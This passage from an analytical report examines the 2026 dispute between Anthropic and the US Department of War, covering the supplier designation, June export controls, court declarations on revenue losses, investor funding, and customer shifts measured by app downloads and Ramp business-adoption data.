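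The procedure under the 2018 act adds to the risk. An agency must normally notify the supplier and hear its response before acting, but it can delay both steps if it decides that national security is urgently at stake. Anthropic learned of its formal designation on March 4 and waited until June 3 for the Department to decide whether to reconsider. The D.C. Circuit found this process fair. Lin, who was considering the other designation, saw no urgency that could justify acting before giving notice and hearing a response.

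### Did Mythos protect Anthropic?

The government kept talking to Anthropic because it wanted the company's newest model, Mythos. On April 7, Anthropic announced a programme to use Mythos to find and fix weaknesses in important software. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access. On April 17, seven weeks after Trump wrote of Anthropic's technology, "We don't need it, we don't want it", Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on Mythos. According to news reports from around that time, which Lin cited, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use the model, and the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to deploy it.

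Lin treated these talks as evidence that officials did not believe Anthropic was a saboteur. The government did not explain the talks to the court. One possible explanation is that an agency could trust a supplier to help find software flaws without trusting its model inside a targeting system. But the National Security Agency is part of the Department of War and does highly sensitive work, so this distinction only partly explains the talks.

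Anthropic had some protection because the government badly wanted its model, Mythos. The company had a way back into federal agencies while its cases were still in court, and officials who needed Mythos had a reason to make exceptions. But the Department reaffirmed the designation in June, after talks had begun. A lab with an ordinary model would have had less to offer, and even Anthropic's advantage would shrink as rivals caught up.

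### Were the June export controls part of the punishment?

In June 2026, the administration used export-control powers to make Anthropic block access to Mythos 5 and the publicly released Fable 5. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this as the first use of export controls on an AI model. The controls applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company suspended both its own access and the public's. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* calls the action "rushed, opaque, and legally dubious", partly because export controls had stopped Americans in the US from using an American model.

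The controls were reportedly a response to a security concern unrelated to military contracts. Anthropic said it understood that the government had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around its safeguards. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) quotes Axios reporting that the White House acted after an urgent warning from Amazon. Anthropic replied that the warning concerned a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

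If that is true, the government treated Anthropic more harshly than competitors whose models posed the same problem, as the forum post argues. The post names OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as one such model, but leaves open whether the reason for the harsher treatment was "ignorance or malice". Officials who had received an urgent warning about one company's model might have acted on it before checking the others. The controls also came within weeks of the Department's decision to reaffirm the designation, but this too is weak evidence of malice, because the White House had a separate reason to act when it did.

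None of these accounts cites a document or an official linking the controls to the contract dispute, so the link is possible but unproven. Even without proof, a lab deciding whether to refuse a demand could reasonably worry that, after a public fight with the administration, officials would give it less benefit of the doubt in every later decision about its models.

### Did the punishment persuade rivals to sign?

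Punishing Anthropic cannot explain xAI's decision, because xAI had agreed to the Pentagon's terms before Hegseth gave Anthropic the ultimatum. OpenAI's case is less clear, because Altman called Michael the day after Hegseth threatened Anthropic. The threat may have hurried him, but the chance to replace a competitor may have done so too. OpenAI was still willing to reopen its contract after the government had carried out the threat.

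Google is the company most likely to have been deterred by the punishment. It gave up most of its demands in the second half of April, soon after the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation. Fear of the same treatment could explain this, but so could Google's weak bargaining position, and no public evidence shows which mattered more.

Lin thought the punishment was meant as a public example, presumably for other AI companies and defense contractors. Technology trade associations told her that their members had seen contracts cancelled and partnerships frozen, and feared similar treatment. Thirty-eight people who work in AI warned that the penalties would discourage open debate about its risks. These groups were trying to help Anthropic win, so their statements are weaker evidence than a company's decision to drop a demand would be.

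Employees of OpenAI and Google also supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, but only in a personal capacity. Neither company filed a brief in its own name before the September ruling, according to the court's docket. The companies may have feared the administration or seen no reason to help a competitor.

Private bargaining still seems fairly safe. OpenAI and Google both asked for limits after Hegseth had threatened Anthropic, and the Department signed with both of them. A lab takes a much greater risk if it lets the disagreement become public and then holds out. Giving in at the last minute may not prevent punishment. Lin read one of the government's filings as conceding that Anthropic would still have been punished if it had accepted the terms on February 27, because the Department no longer trusted it. If she was right, a lab that fears punishment has reason to settle well before any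 deadline, while the talks are still private.

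## What did refusal cost Anthropic?

Anthropic put four kinds of sales at risk by refusing the Pentagon's terms. It could lose its Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million over two years, and its sales to the rest of the government. Defense contractors might drop Claude to protect their military business, and customers with no military work might decide that Anthropic was too risky a supplier.

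The losses beyond the contract itself would come mostly from the penalties and the publicity.

### What Anthropic told the court

Three executives described the damage in court declarations when Anthropic sued in March. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, published a Reuters list of their main claims.

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, expected the company to lose more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of continuing contracts) from existing and expected work for the Department. The 2025 award could have averaged only $100 million a year, so he was evidently counting other business too. Anthropic had expected more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue from the whole public sector in 2026. Ramasamy warned that this revenue could "shrink substantially or disappear altogether" if defense contractors cut ties with Anthropic. He added that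 the public sector run-rate had quadrupled between December and January, and that Anthropic projected multiple billions of dollars from this business within five years.

Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, estimated that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court* reprints much of his declaration. The loss would depend on how customers interpreted the government's actions. If they thought they had to remove Claude only from work for the Department, hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue would be at risk. If they feared they could lose federal contracts over any dealings with Anthropic, the loss would be much larger. Defense contractors were the most likely to take that broader view, and Rao thought revenue from them and from others who depended on the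 Department could fall by 50% to 100%. His estimate for the whole company accounts for how likely each customer was to take the broader view.

Contractors had some reason to be nervous. A major investor told Rao that the Department had asked several of the investor's portfolio companies about their use of Claude.

Paul Smith, the chief commercial officer, said the partner that moved its Food and Drug Administration work to a rival model had been expected to bring in more than $100 million in revenue. He also said the dispute had disrupted talks worth about $180 million in total with financial institutions. One customer had paused a $15 million contract, and a financial technology company had cut a $10 million contract to $5 million, blaming the "situation" with the Pentagon. At a hearing on March 10, Anthropic's lawyer added that a pharmaceutical company wanted to shorten its contract by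 ten months, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*.

Smith's examples are better evidence than the forecasts because they describe what customers had already done. They add up to about $300 million, but most of that was business Anthropic hoped to win or talks that had stalled. The $5 million cut was the only one to a signed contract that Smith gave a figure for.

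The executives' figures also overlap. Rao's hundreds of millions probably include Ramasamy's $150 million, for instance, so adding the figures would count some losses twice.

### How reliable were the forecasts?

To get the emergency order it wanted, Anthropic had to show that waiting would cause harm that a later court victory could not repair. Its executives had a reason, then, to give high estimates of the damage and to stress how it might spread. Their case for urgency worked to the extent that Judge Lin moved the main hearing up from April 3 to March 24.

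One reason to take the forecasts seriously is that people who lie in a court declaration risk prosecution for perjury. Another is that the government offered no competing estimate, and in August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described Rao's forecast as unrebutted. Anthropic also argued in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that it could not recover lost sales from the government, even if it won.

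The D.C. Circuit was less impressed. In its April ruling it called the company's interests "primarily financial in nature", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

Rao's largest figure was never really tested. It depended on the penalties staying in place and many customers interpreting them broadly, but Lin suspended the broadest penalties 17 days after Anthropic sued. The designation that remained was very close to Rao's narrow scenario, so "hundreds of millions" is the fairer forecast to compare with what happened. Some cautious contractors may still have acted as if the broader ban applied.

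### Who left, and who came back?

Federal agencies were the first to leave. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies, ended an agreement to supply Claude across the government and removed Anthropic from its AI platform. The State Department switched its chatbot from Claude to OpenAI, according to PPC Land. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, ordered Anthropic to stop work. PPC Land also reports Lin's finding that three deals fell through soon after the blacklisting.

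Many of these decisions did not last. On April 6 the government told the court that it had restored access to Anthropic's products and instructed contractors to reinstate its services, according to Mondaq. The government's lawyers later argued that Anthropic did not need a permanent order, since agencies had not yet terminated its federal contracts and its valuation had risen. Lin replied that this was because of her injunction. She was surely right about the contracts, because agencies had started cutting Anthropic off within hours of Trump's post.

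However, an agency that restores access to Claude can still give its next project to a competitor, especially if the president has said that the government will never do business with Anthropic again.

The Department of War did not return to Anthropic, and by the fall it had moved nearly all its classified work to other models. Anthropic therefore lost whatever the Department would still have spent under the 2025 award, an amount that is not public.

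The number of defense contractors that left is less clear. One federal contractor, for which Anthropic had built custom applications, said it might suspend that work or remove Claude from systems already in use. Others paused joint projects. Microsoft, which owns a stake in Anthropic, told the court that removing Anthropic's software would be expensive for government suppliers and that some might have no alternative. If Microsoft was right, the obstacles that slowed the Pentagon's own switch would also have protected some of Anthropic's sales, because contractors facing an expensive replacement had good reason to wait for the courts to rule.

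### What happened to revenue?

Anthropic's sales grew very quickly before and after the ban. The run-rate figures below come from Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026), SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic taps Google and Broadcom for yet more AI chips* (2026) and MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. The last row is from Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), which took the number from Bloomberg.

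| When | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | Run-rate |
| February 2026, shortly before the ban | About $14 billion | Run-rate |
| By March 3 | Over $19 billion | Run-rate |
| April 6 | Over $30 billion | Run-rate |
| Around June | $47 billion | Run-rate |
| July to September | $16.8 billion | Revenue for the quarter |

Run-rate revenue is revenue from a recent period scaled up to a year, so a fast-growing company can report a run-rate far above what it has ever earned. In early March, when Anthropic's run-rate was over $19 billion, Rao told the court that the company had earned more than $5 billion in its history. The third-quarter figure is actual revenue, and four such quarters would total about $67 billion.

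Bloomberg's March figure is weak evidence of the dispute's effect, because most of the growth behind it came before the ban. The next five weeks are better evidence, because customers were most uncertain then. The run-rate rose by more than half in that period, and the number of businesses spending at least $1 million a year on Claude rose from 500 at the end of February to more than 1,000 by April 6. Some large customers may have left, but far more joined or increased their spending.

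Growth slowed later in the year. Third-quarter revenue was 45% higher than in the previous quarter, which implies revenue of about $11.6 billion from April to June. Mowshowitz considered this growth disappointing by the company's standards. He blamed unpopular Claude models, a strong new model from OpenAI and concerns about how Anthropic retains data from users of Fable, and he mentioned claims that customers use less AI in the summer. The dispute could also have contributed, since a customer alarmed by it in March might have had an annual contract and left only when it came up for renewal.

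**How big was the contract by comparison?** The contract was worth at most $200 million over two years. Spread evenly, that is $25 million a quarter, or 0.15% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Even the full $200 million equals about 1.2% of that quarter's revenue. The contract was also small when Anthropic refused, since $100 million a year was about 0.7% of the February run-rate.

These percentages help explain why Anthropic could afford to give up the contract, but they understate what it was risking. They leave out the other three kinds of sales, as well as future government work, which Anthropic expected to be worth far more than a set of prototypes. Amodei also could not have known in February how large the company would be by September. If the penalties had cost Anthropic $3 billion, for example, which fits Rao's "multiple billions", that would have been about 16% of its run-rate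 in early March.

The loss in Rao's narrow forecast looks easier to absorb. Even $900 million would be about 3% of what Anthropic earned in the second and third quarters together.

### Why doesn't the growth settle the question?

Anthropic's growth shows that the company survived its dispute with the Pentagon comfortably. Calculating what the dispute cost would require knowing how much Anthropic would have earned without it. If it would have earned $18 billion in the third quarter, for example, the dispute would have cost it $1.2 billion that quarter, six times the contract ceiling, even though revenue grew by 45%.

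The true effect could also have been positive, because the refusal may have attracted some customers while driving others away. Quartz argued that the dispute gave Anthropic "a clear moral identity", though it attributed the revenue growth mostly to enterprise customers. A company could gain thousands of individual subscribers this way and still lose money overall if a few large contractors left.

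If Anthropic had more demand than it had computing power to serve, it could have given a departing customer's share to a waiting customer. Losing the first customer would then have cost it little revenue, at least until it had spare capacity.

Anthropic could answer much of this question from its sales records. The most useful comparison would be between defense contractors and similar companies with no military business. Suppose each group spent $100 million a quarter on Claude before the ban, and six months later the contractors spend $160 million a quarter and the others $200 million. Sales to contractors have grown by 60%, but they are $40 million a quarter lower than if they had grown as fast as sales to the other companies.

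Comparing contractors with banks would hide part of the loss if the dispute also made banks nervous about Claude. Spending by foreign companies that sell nothing to the US government would be a useful second check. Anthropic could also look at how many customers renewed, how much they committed to spend and what reasons they gave for leaving. Timing would help too, because if fear of the government was driving customers away, contractors should have become more willing to buy after Lin's injunction in March and less willing after the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation in September.

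### What did Anthropic tell investors?

Anthropic had to describe the dispute again to potential investors in the prospectus for its initial public offering (its first sale of shares to the public). The prospectus became public on October 26, but Reuters had seen a version at the start of the month.

In that version, Anthropic said the ban and the designation might cause "material revenue losses or business disruptions", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It cited the June export controls as another example of how government action could hurt the business. The government had since lifted those controls and Anthropic had restored access to the models, but the company warned that something similar could happen again.

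In the public version, Anthropic also warned that the dispute could make customers delay purchases, decide against buying or ask for extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It said the dispute could seriously damage its reputation even if it won in court. A customer who insists on the right to leave if the government acts again may keep paying the same price, but Anthropic can rely less on that revenue.

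A prospectus is a weak guide to whether any of this has happened. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from investor lawsuits over undisclosed ones, so they have reason to include anything plausible. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) notes that such warnings are routine and that SpaceX gave one about its own relations with US agencies. In March, Anthropic wanted an injunction, so it had an incentive to exaggerate its losses. In October it wanted to sell shares, so it had an incentive to make the business look healthy while still disclosing the danger.

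According to the prospectus, contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue. This supports the view that the company did not depend on government money, but it does not show that government sales collapsed. At the third quarter's pace, 1% of annual revenue would be about $670 million, more than the half a billion dollars Ramasamy had expected from the public sector in 2026. The percentage could have fallen just because commercial sales grew quickly. It may also leave out Claude sold inside products from Palantir and other contractors.

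Anthropic earns much more from businesses than from government agencies. MediaPost reported that companies and other institutions supplied more than 80% of its revenue. If government agencies supply at most 1%, losing one-eightieth of those business sales would cost Anthropic as much as losing every government agency. Hegseth's attempt to ban commercial dealings with Anthropic therefore threatened it far more than the end of the Pentagon contract did.

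### Did investors pull back?

Rao warned the court that the damage could compound, because investors avoid companies that are losing customers, and customers avoid companies that seem short of money. Anthropic had raised more than $60 billion from investors by then, and he said it would be unable to train its next generation of models if they stopped investing.

In May, while the Department was still excluding Anthropic, the company raised $65 billion, about as much as it had raised in its whole history up to March. Fortune (2026) described the demand for shares as "relentless". The deal valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to GovConWire.

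Lin's injunction probably helped by suspending the penalties that threatened ordinary commercial sales. But investors also knew that the Pentagon was replacing Claude and that one designation remained in force, and they evidently thought Anthropic could prosper without the Pentagon as a customer. By late October, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's count. In the first half of the year, it had taken in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent.

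Investors might have paid more without the dispute. At a valuation of $965 billion, a 1% discount is worth $9.65 billion, or 48 times the contract ceiling. Nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether investors applied such a discount. After the export controls in June, Fortune (2026) questioned whether the valuation fully reflected the government's willingness to switch off Anthropic's flagship product overnight. That worry goes beyond the contract dispute, and no evidence connects the two, but investors would care about both.

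Small changes in borrowing costs also matter to a company with Anthropic's spending plans. Mowshowitz puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times its cash. If Anthropic borrowed $100 billion of that, and lenders charged an extra tenth of a percentage point because they feared the government, it would pay another $100 million a year. That is the most the Pentagon contract could have paid per year, on average.

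## Did customers move to the lab that refused?

Some customers moved to Anthropic. Claude reached the top of Apple's US App Store within two days of Anthropic's refusal, and a boycott of ChatGPT spread quickly. But probably only a small share of ChatGPT's users left. Businesses also bought much more from Anthropic in the spring, though the rise began months before the refusal and slowed sharply over the summer.

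A lab that refuses alone may be counting on customers to make up for the lost contract, as in the version of the two-lab game where customers reward a lab for refusing when its rival accepts. The evidence suggests that customers do reward such a lab, but it doesn't show by how much.

### What did app users do?

Sensor Tower, a company that tracks mobile app use, estimated that US downloads of Claude rose 37% on Friday, February 27, and another 51% on Saturday, roughly doubling in two days (Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*). Claude's revenue from subscriptions bought in the app rose by about a quarter each day.

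On Friday, the day after Amodei refused, ChatGPT's US downloads rose too, by 14%. On Saturday, once people had heard about OpenAI's agreement, they fell by 13%, and ChatGPT's uninstalls rose 295% from the day before. One-star reviews rose 775%. The first new Claude users therefore probably came because of Anthropic's stand, or the publicity around it, and anger at OpenAI led more people to switch a day later.

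Claude took first place in the App Store that Saturday, with ChatGPT second, Axios reported in *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*. On March 2, Claude had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

Claude was already climbing the app rankings before the refusal. It ranked 124th on January 28 and, by Lee's account, rose more than 20 places in the week after February 22. That puts it somewhere in the twenties on February 22, so it had made most of the climb before Amodei's statement. But an app needs far more downloads to go from 20th to first than from 120th to 100th.

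### How many people left ChatGPT?

A 295% rise in uninstalls means that almost four times as many people deleted the ChatGPT app as on the day before. Very few people delete an app on an ordinary day, so the rise doesn't mean that ChatGPT lost a large share of its users.

Sensor Tower did not publish the number of uninstalls, so this example uses an invented baseline in which one user in 2,000 deletes ChatGPT on a normal day. A 295% rise would bring that to about one in 500. Lee found that uninstalls from February 28 to March 3 averaged three times their level in the previous 30 days. At the same invented baseline, ChatGPT would have lost 0.6% of its users over those four days, and a third of those losses would have happened anyway.

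Some people who deleted the app may have kept using the website or reinstalled the app later, and deleting an app does not cancel a subscription.

The number of people using ChatGPT each day is a better measure. In the US it fell by 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but according to Lee it was only 2% lower than a week earlier, so most of the drop was probably the usual weekend dip. Lee also reported a 17% fall in US visits to ChatGPT's website, but this compared a Sunday with the previous Monday, which would exaggerate any decline.

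ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's. If Claude had doubled its audience entirely with people who left ChatGPT, ChatGPT would have lost less than 2% of its own. Customers switching that weekend could therefore transform Claude's consumer business while barely affecting OpenAI's.

The QuitGPT campaign organised much of the protest, but it began before the Pentagon deal. Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* (2026) dates it to early February, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (2026) dates it to January. Supporters objected to a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political group that backs Trump. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reports that they also objected to the immigration agency ICE's use of a tool that runs on an OpenAI model to screen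 job applicants.

The organisers' count rose from 17,000 sign-ups, in an early report by Attack of the Fanboy, to 700,000 and then 2.5 million. A later newsletter article, psstpsst's *Raving Against the Machine*, says the campaign got more than four million people to cancel their subscriptions. That is almost certainly too high. According to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, the 2.5 million included people who had only pledged to stop using ChatGPT or posted about the boycott. Even if all 2.5 million had left, they would have been about 0.3% of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users.

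Paying customers matter more to revenue than users in general. Tom's Guide reported that the 700,000 had pledged to cancel subscriptions costing $20 a month. If all of them had canceled, OpenAI would have lost $168 million a year, more than Anthropic's Pentagon contract could have paid per year on average. If one in ten had, the loss would have been about $17 million a year. Anthropic would have gained only part of the lost revenue, because QuitGPT also recommended Gemini and several smaller services (Euronews, 2026).

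### How long did the boycott last?

Sensor Tower's later figures suggest that the reaction was strongest in March and had faded considerably by April. The Verge's *ChatGPT downloads are slowing* reported that uninstalls were up 413% year over year in March and 132% in April. Part of both increases came from ChatGPT having many more users than in 2025, since an app with more users gets more uninstalls.

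In April, ChatGPT had 78% more monthly users than a year earlier and 2.32 times as many uninstalls, so uninstalls per user were about 30% higher. The Verge gives no user growth for March, but growth was 168% in January. If March's growth was between the January and April figures, uninstalls per user that month were roughly two to three times as high as a year earlier.

Futurism attributes the March figure to the Pentagon contract, which is plausible given the jump on February 28. The smaller excess in April is harder to attribute to the contract, because by then people may have been leaving for a better chatbot. ChatGPT was still gaining users, and its downloads over the preceding months were 14% higher than a year earlier, according to a version of the Verge article posted on AIChief. Claude's downloads were 11 times as high as a year earlier, from a much smaller start.

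### Did businesses switch too?

The best monthly evidence on businesses comes from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and pays bills for its customers. The Ramp AI Index records the share of those customers that paid a given AI provider any amount in a month, and it now draws on more than 85,000 US businesses (Ramp, 2026). The latest figures, for October, come from *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) by Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist.

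| Month | Anthropic | Anthropic's change, in percentage points | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 16.7% | +1.6 | 36.8% |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | +2.8 | 35.9% |
| February | 24.4% | +4.9 | 34.4% or 35.4% |
| March | 30.6% | +6.3 | 35.2% |
| April | 34.4% | +3.8 | 32.3% |
| *April, new method (implied)* | *38.5%* | | *39.6%* |
| May | 41.0% | +2.5 | 39.5% |
| June | 42.4% | +1.4 | 39.5% |
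| July | 43.5% | +1.1 | 39.7% |
| August | 43.8%, later revised to 43.5% | +0.3 | 39.8%, later revised to 39.5% |
| September | 43.8% | +0.2 | 40.6% |
| October | 44.8% | +1.1 | 40.6% |

Ramp did not publish OpenAI's share for February. The 1.5-point fall it reported at the time implies 34.4%, but the 11-point gap it reported a month later implies 35.4%.

The series also has a break. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (2026) announced that Anthropic had taken the lead in April. A month later, in *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026), Ramp changed its method to capture more of the spending by large companies. The April figures in italics are the May figures minus the changes Ramp reported for that month, and they show OpenAI still slightly ahead. Anthropic therefore overtook OpenAI in April or May, depending on the method.

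Startups and companies keen on new technology are overrepresented among Ramp's customers. Ramp (2025) called it "a fair criticism" that such businesses may be more likely than others to adopt AI. The bias probably favors Anthropic in particular. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* found that 66% of venture-backed businesses paid for Anthropic in March and 59% paid for OpenAI. Anthropic also led in software, finance and professional services, while OpenAI led in every other sector.

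FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out that the index leaves out free tools and AI features inside other software, and doesn't measure how heavily each business uses what it buys. A company with one Claude subscription counts as much as one that spends millions. The index also leaves out employees' personal accounts, where a boycott would be easiest to join.

After the March figures came out, Ramp wrote that businesses had "shrugged off" the government's designation of Anthropic. That is fair for Ramp's customers as a whole, but the published breakdown does not show defense contractors, which had the most to fear from the designation, separately.

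### Did the refusal cause the increase?

Anthropic gained 4.9 points in February, its largest monthly gain until then. Amodei refused on the 26th, so almost all of that month's purchases came before the refusal. The dispute had reached the press by mid-February and may have helped a little before then, but it cannot explain Anthropic's earlier growth. Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* reported that Anthropic was already gaining 2.1 points a month in October 2025.

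March was the first full month after the refusal. Anthropic gained 6.3 points, but the effect of the refusal depends on what would have happened otherwise:

- If Anthropic had repeated February's gain, the refusal added 1.4 points.
- If its growth would have fallen back to January's pace, the refusal added 3.5 points.
- If its growth would have kept accelerating as it did between January and February, Anthropic would have gained 7 points anyway, and the refusal added nothing.

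The middle of that range, 1.4 points, is not worth much money by itself. In a sample of 70,000 businesses, it is about 1,000 customers. If each had 50 employees and spent $11.38 per employee, as the median AI-buying business on Ramp did in May, together they would spend about $570,000 a month on AI. A single company with 100 employees in the top 1% of spenders would spend about $745,000.

OpenAI's figures do not match the timing of its deal well either. Its share fell 1.5 points in February, the largest fall Ramp had recorded for any AI company, but most of that month came before the agreement. Its share then barely moved in March, or even rose, depending on which February figure is right. The 2.9-point fall in April fits a boycott better, because a business that cancelled in March might already have paid for that month. However, the new method puts OpenAI's April share more than seven points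 higher than the old index did. The old index was missing many of OpenAI's customers, and some of the apparent decline may have come from changes in how businesses paid.

Better products explain Anthropic's early growth more easily than a political reaction does. Kharazian credits the company's rise to Claude Code, its programming tool, and Claude Cowork, an agent that does office work. Engineering teams still accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. Axios noted at the time of the ban that Claude was already doing very well with businesses after several product launches. In monthly totals, the effect of an advertising campaign or a new model in February would look the same as a political reaction.

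Kharazian nevertheless doubted that product quality fully explained Anthropic's success. He argued in Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* that OpenAI's rival programming tool, Codex, was about as good as Claude Code and cheaper. Anthropic was short of computing power and had to limit customers' use, yet it won about 70% of first-time buyers who chose between the two companies. He suggested that Claude had become "cool", and mentioned that the singer Katy Perry and Senator Brian Schatz had started using it after the backlash against OpenAI.

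Reputation could explain why businesses paid more for a similar product, but the products may have differed more than benchmarks suggested, and engineers who already knew Claude Code had a reason to stay with it. The 70% figure is also for February, so it mostly describes choices buyers made before the refusal. The examples of Perry and Schatz are better evidence of how the publicity helped Claude with consumers than of why companies bought it.

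*Pathways to AGI* (2026) reads the App Store surge as a sign that Anthropic's mission and its market may be aligned. One weekend of downloads is too little evidence for that, and installing a free app did not require people to pay more, accept a worse product or give up ChatGPT.

### Did Anthropic's new customers leave OpenAI?

Business customers mostly did not switch from OpenAI to Anthropic in January. About 79% of Anthropic's business customers also paid for OpenAI, and each company lost around 4% of its customers a month, according to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026). If businesses had been replacing ChatGPT with Claude, OpenAI should have been losing customers faster than Anthropic.

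The picture had changed by the spring. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reported that 52% of businesses that paid for either lab paid for both. If that applies to the April figures under the old method, about 44% of all businesses in the sample paid for at least one of the two labs, and 23% paid for both. It is then possible to compare April with January:

| Share of businesses paying for | January | April, estimated |
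|---|---|---|
| OpenAI only | 20% | 9% |
| Both | 16% | 23% |
| Anthropic only | 4% | 12% |

Many OpenAI customers evidently added Claude, and others seem to have dropped OpenAI or chosen Anthropic from the start. According to the same release, 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another provider. That supports the idea that customers really switched, but it doesn't show when or why. The old index was also missing OpenAI customers, which would make this estimate overstate how many businesses paid only for Anthropic.

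Individuals often use several chatbots too. In the small survey reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), only 17.6% of respondents used a single one, so a person who downloads Claude may well keep ChatGPT. Of the 14 people who had switched to Claude as their main chatbot, 11 came from ChatGPT. One would expect this because ChatGPT is the largest chatbot, and it is not evidence that the Pentagon deal made them switch.

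### What evidence could settle it?

None of these sources records what customers did and also reliably explains why. OpenAI probably has data that comes close. When Alfred Stephen, a software developer in Singapore, cancelled his subscription during the early boycott, OpenAI asked him in a survey what it could have done to keep him. He was already unhappy with ChatGPT's coding and its rambling answers, and Brockman's donation finally led him to cancel. Counting him only as a political protester or only as a dissatisfied customer would leave out part of his reason for leaving.

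A good survey would ask both customers who switched and those who stayed to rank several reasons for their choice. The answers could show how customers explain their decisions, but people may cite principle when they acted mainly for convenience.

Gemini's downloads give a rough idea of how Claude's would have changed without the dispute, since Google had not yet signed its own agreement. Gemini's US downloads rose about 9% a day over the two days when Claude's doubled, compared with a usual 2%. If news about AI lifted every chatbot as much as Gemini, Claude's downloads were still about 74% higher than that would explain (2.07 divided by 1.19). But QuitGPT was sending people to Gemini, so some of Gemini's increase may have come from the same protest, in which case this adjustment understates the effect on Claude.

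Ramp could get better evidence by dividing its own data by state. Suppose Claude's share had been rising at the same pace in strongly Democratic and strongly Republican states, and then between February and April it rose by 10 points in the Democratic states and 8 in the Republican ones. The two-point difference would suggest that politics affected purchases. But it would miss customers the refusal won equally in both groups, whether they admired it or first heard of Claude because of it.

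### Did the gains last?

Anthropic kept the customers it had gained. Its share of Ramp businesses continued to rise after the spring and was 4.2 points above OpenAI's in October. But Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) reported that Anthropic's monthly gains had shrunk to 1.4 points by June, and they fell almost to nothing in August and September. OpenAI stopped losing share in May and gained 1.1 points in September, more than four times Anthropic's gain that month.

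Other measures show the lead switching between the two companies. Slash, another provider of business cards, reported in *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026) that Anthropic "retook the lead" in July, so OpenAI must have been ahead shortly before. Among Ramp customers that track their purchases of tokens (the units in which labs charge for text), Anthropic's share of spending rose from 51.3% in late September to 60.5% four weeks later. Customers may have been responding to new models and prices, but they were clearly not leaving Anthropic over the appeals court's September 25 decision to uphold the designation.

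Anthropic's revenue grew by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, after growing by $6.8 billion in the second, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026). Price cuts seem to explain much of the slowdown. A typical task costs about 40% less on Claude Opus 5.5 than on the previous model. By one estimate, the quarter's price cuts accounted for $600 million, or about two-fifths, of the $1.44 billion drop in growth.

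The refusal may still have brought Anthropic a lasting benefit, but the slowdown shows that goodwill did not protect the company from ordinary competition. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reported that in its first month Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable and most expensive public model, made up only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from the company. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reported that by September some businesses were steering staff towards cheaper models by default.

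About 1% of businesses account for 80% of Ramp customers' spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, and most of them are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Their engineers' choices affect Anthropic's revenue far more than a consumer boycott does. A principled refusal could still influence those engineers, but the spending data can't show whether they chose Anthropic because they admire it or because they prefer Claude Code.

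### Did Google and xAI face a backlash?

xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms before OpenAI did, and QuitGPT strongly advised its supporters against using Grok. Businesses were not put off. Fewer than 2% of Ramp's customers paid for xAI in February, but 4% did in July and 6.3% in October. It gained 2.2 points in October alone, twice as much as Anthropic. Kharazian thinks xAI is following Anthropic's path, with a good programming tool and a popular agent. Consumers may have reacted differently, and xAI might have grown faster without its military work, but any penalty from businesses was too small to stop its rise.

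Whether Google lost customers is harder to judge. QuitGPT was recommending Gemini in early March, although the press had already reported that Google was negotiating with the Pentagon. Sensor Tower's daily figures end on March 3, several weeks before Google signed, so they don't cover how Gemini's users responded. Ramp's index is little help because many businesses get Gemini at no extra charge with Google's office software. Google's share of token spending was 1.6% in late September and 1.9% in late October, but these figures are from months after it signed, too late to tell whether there was a drop at the time.

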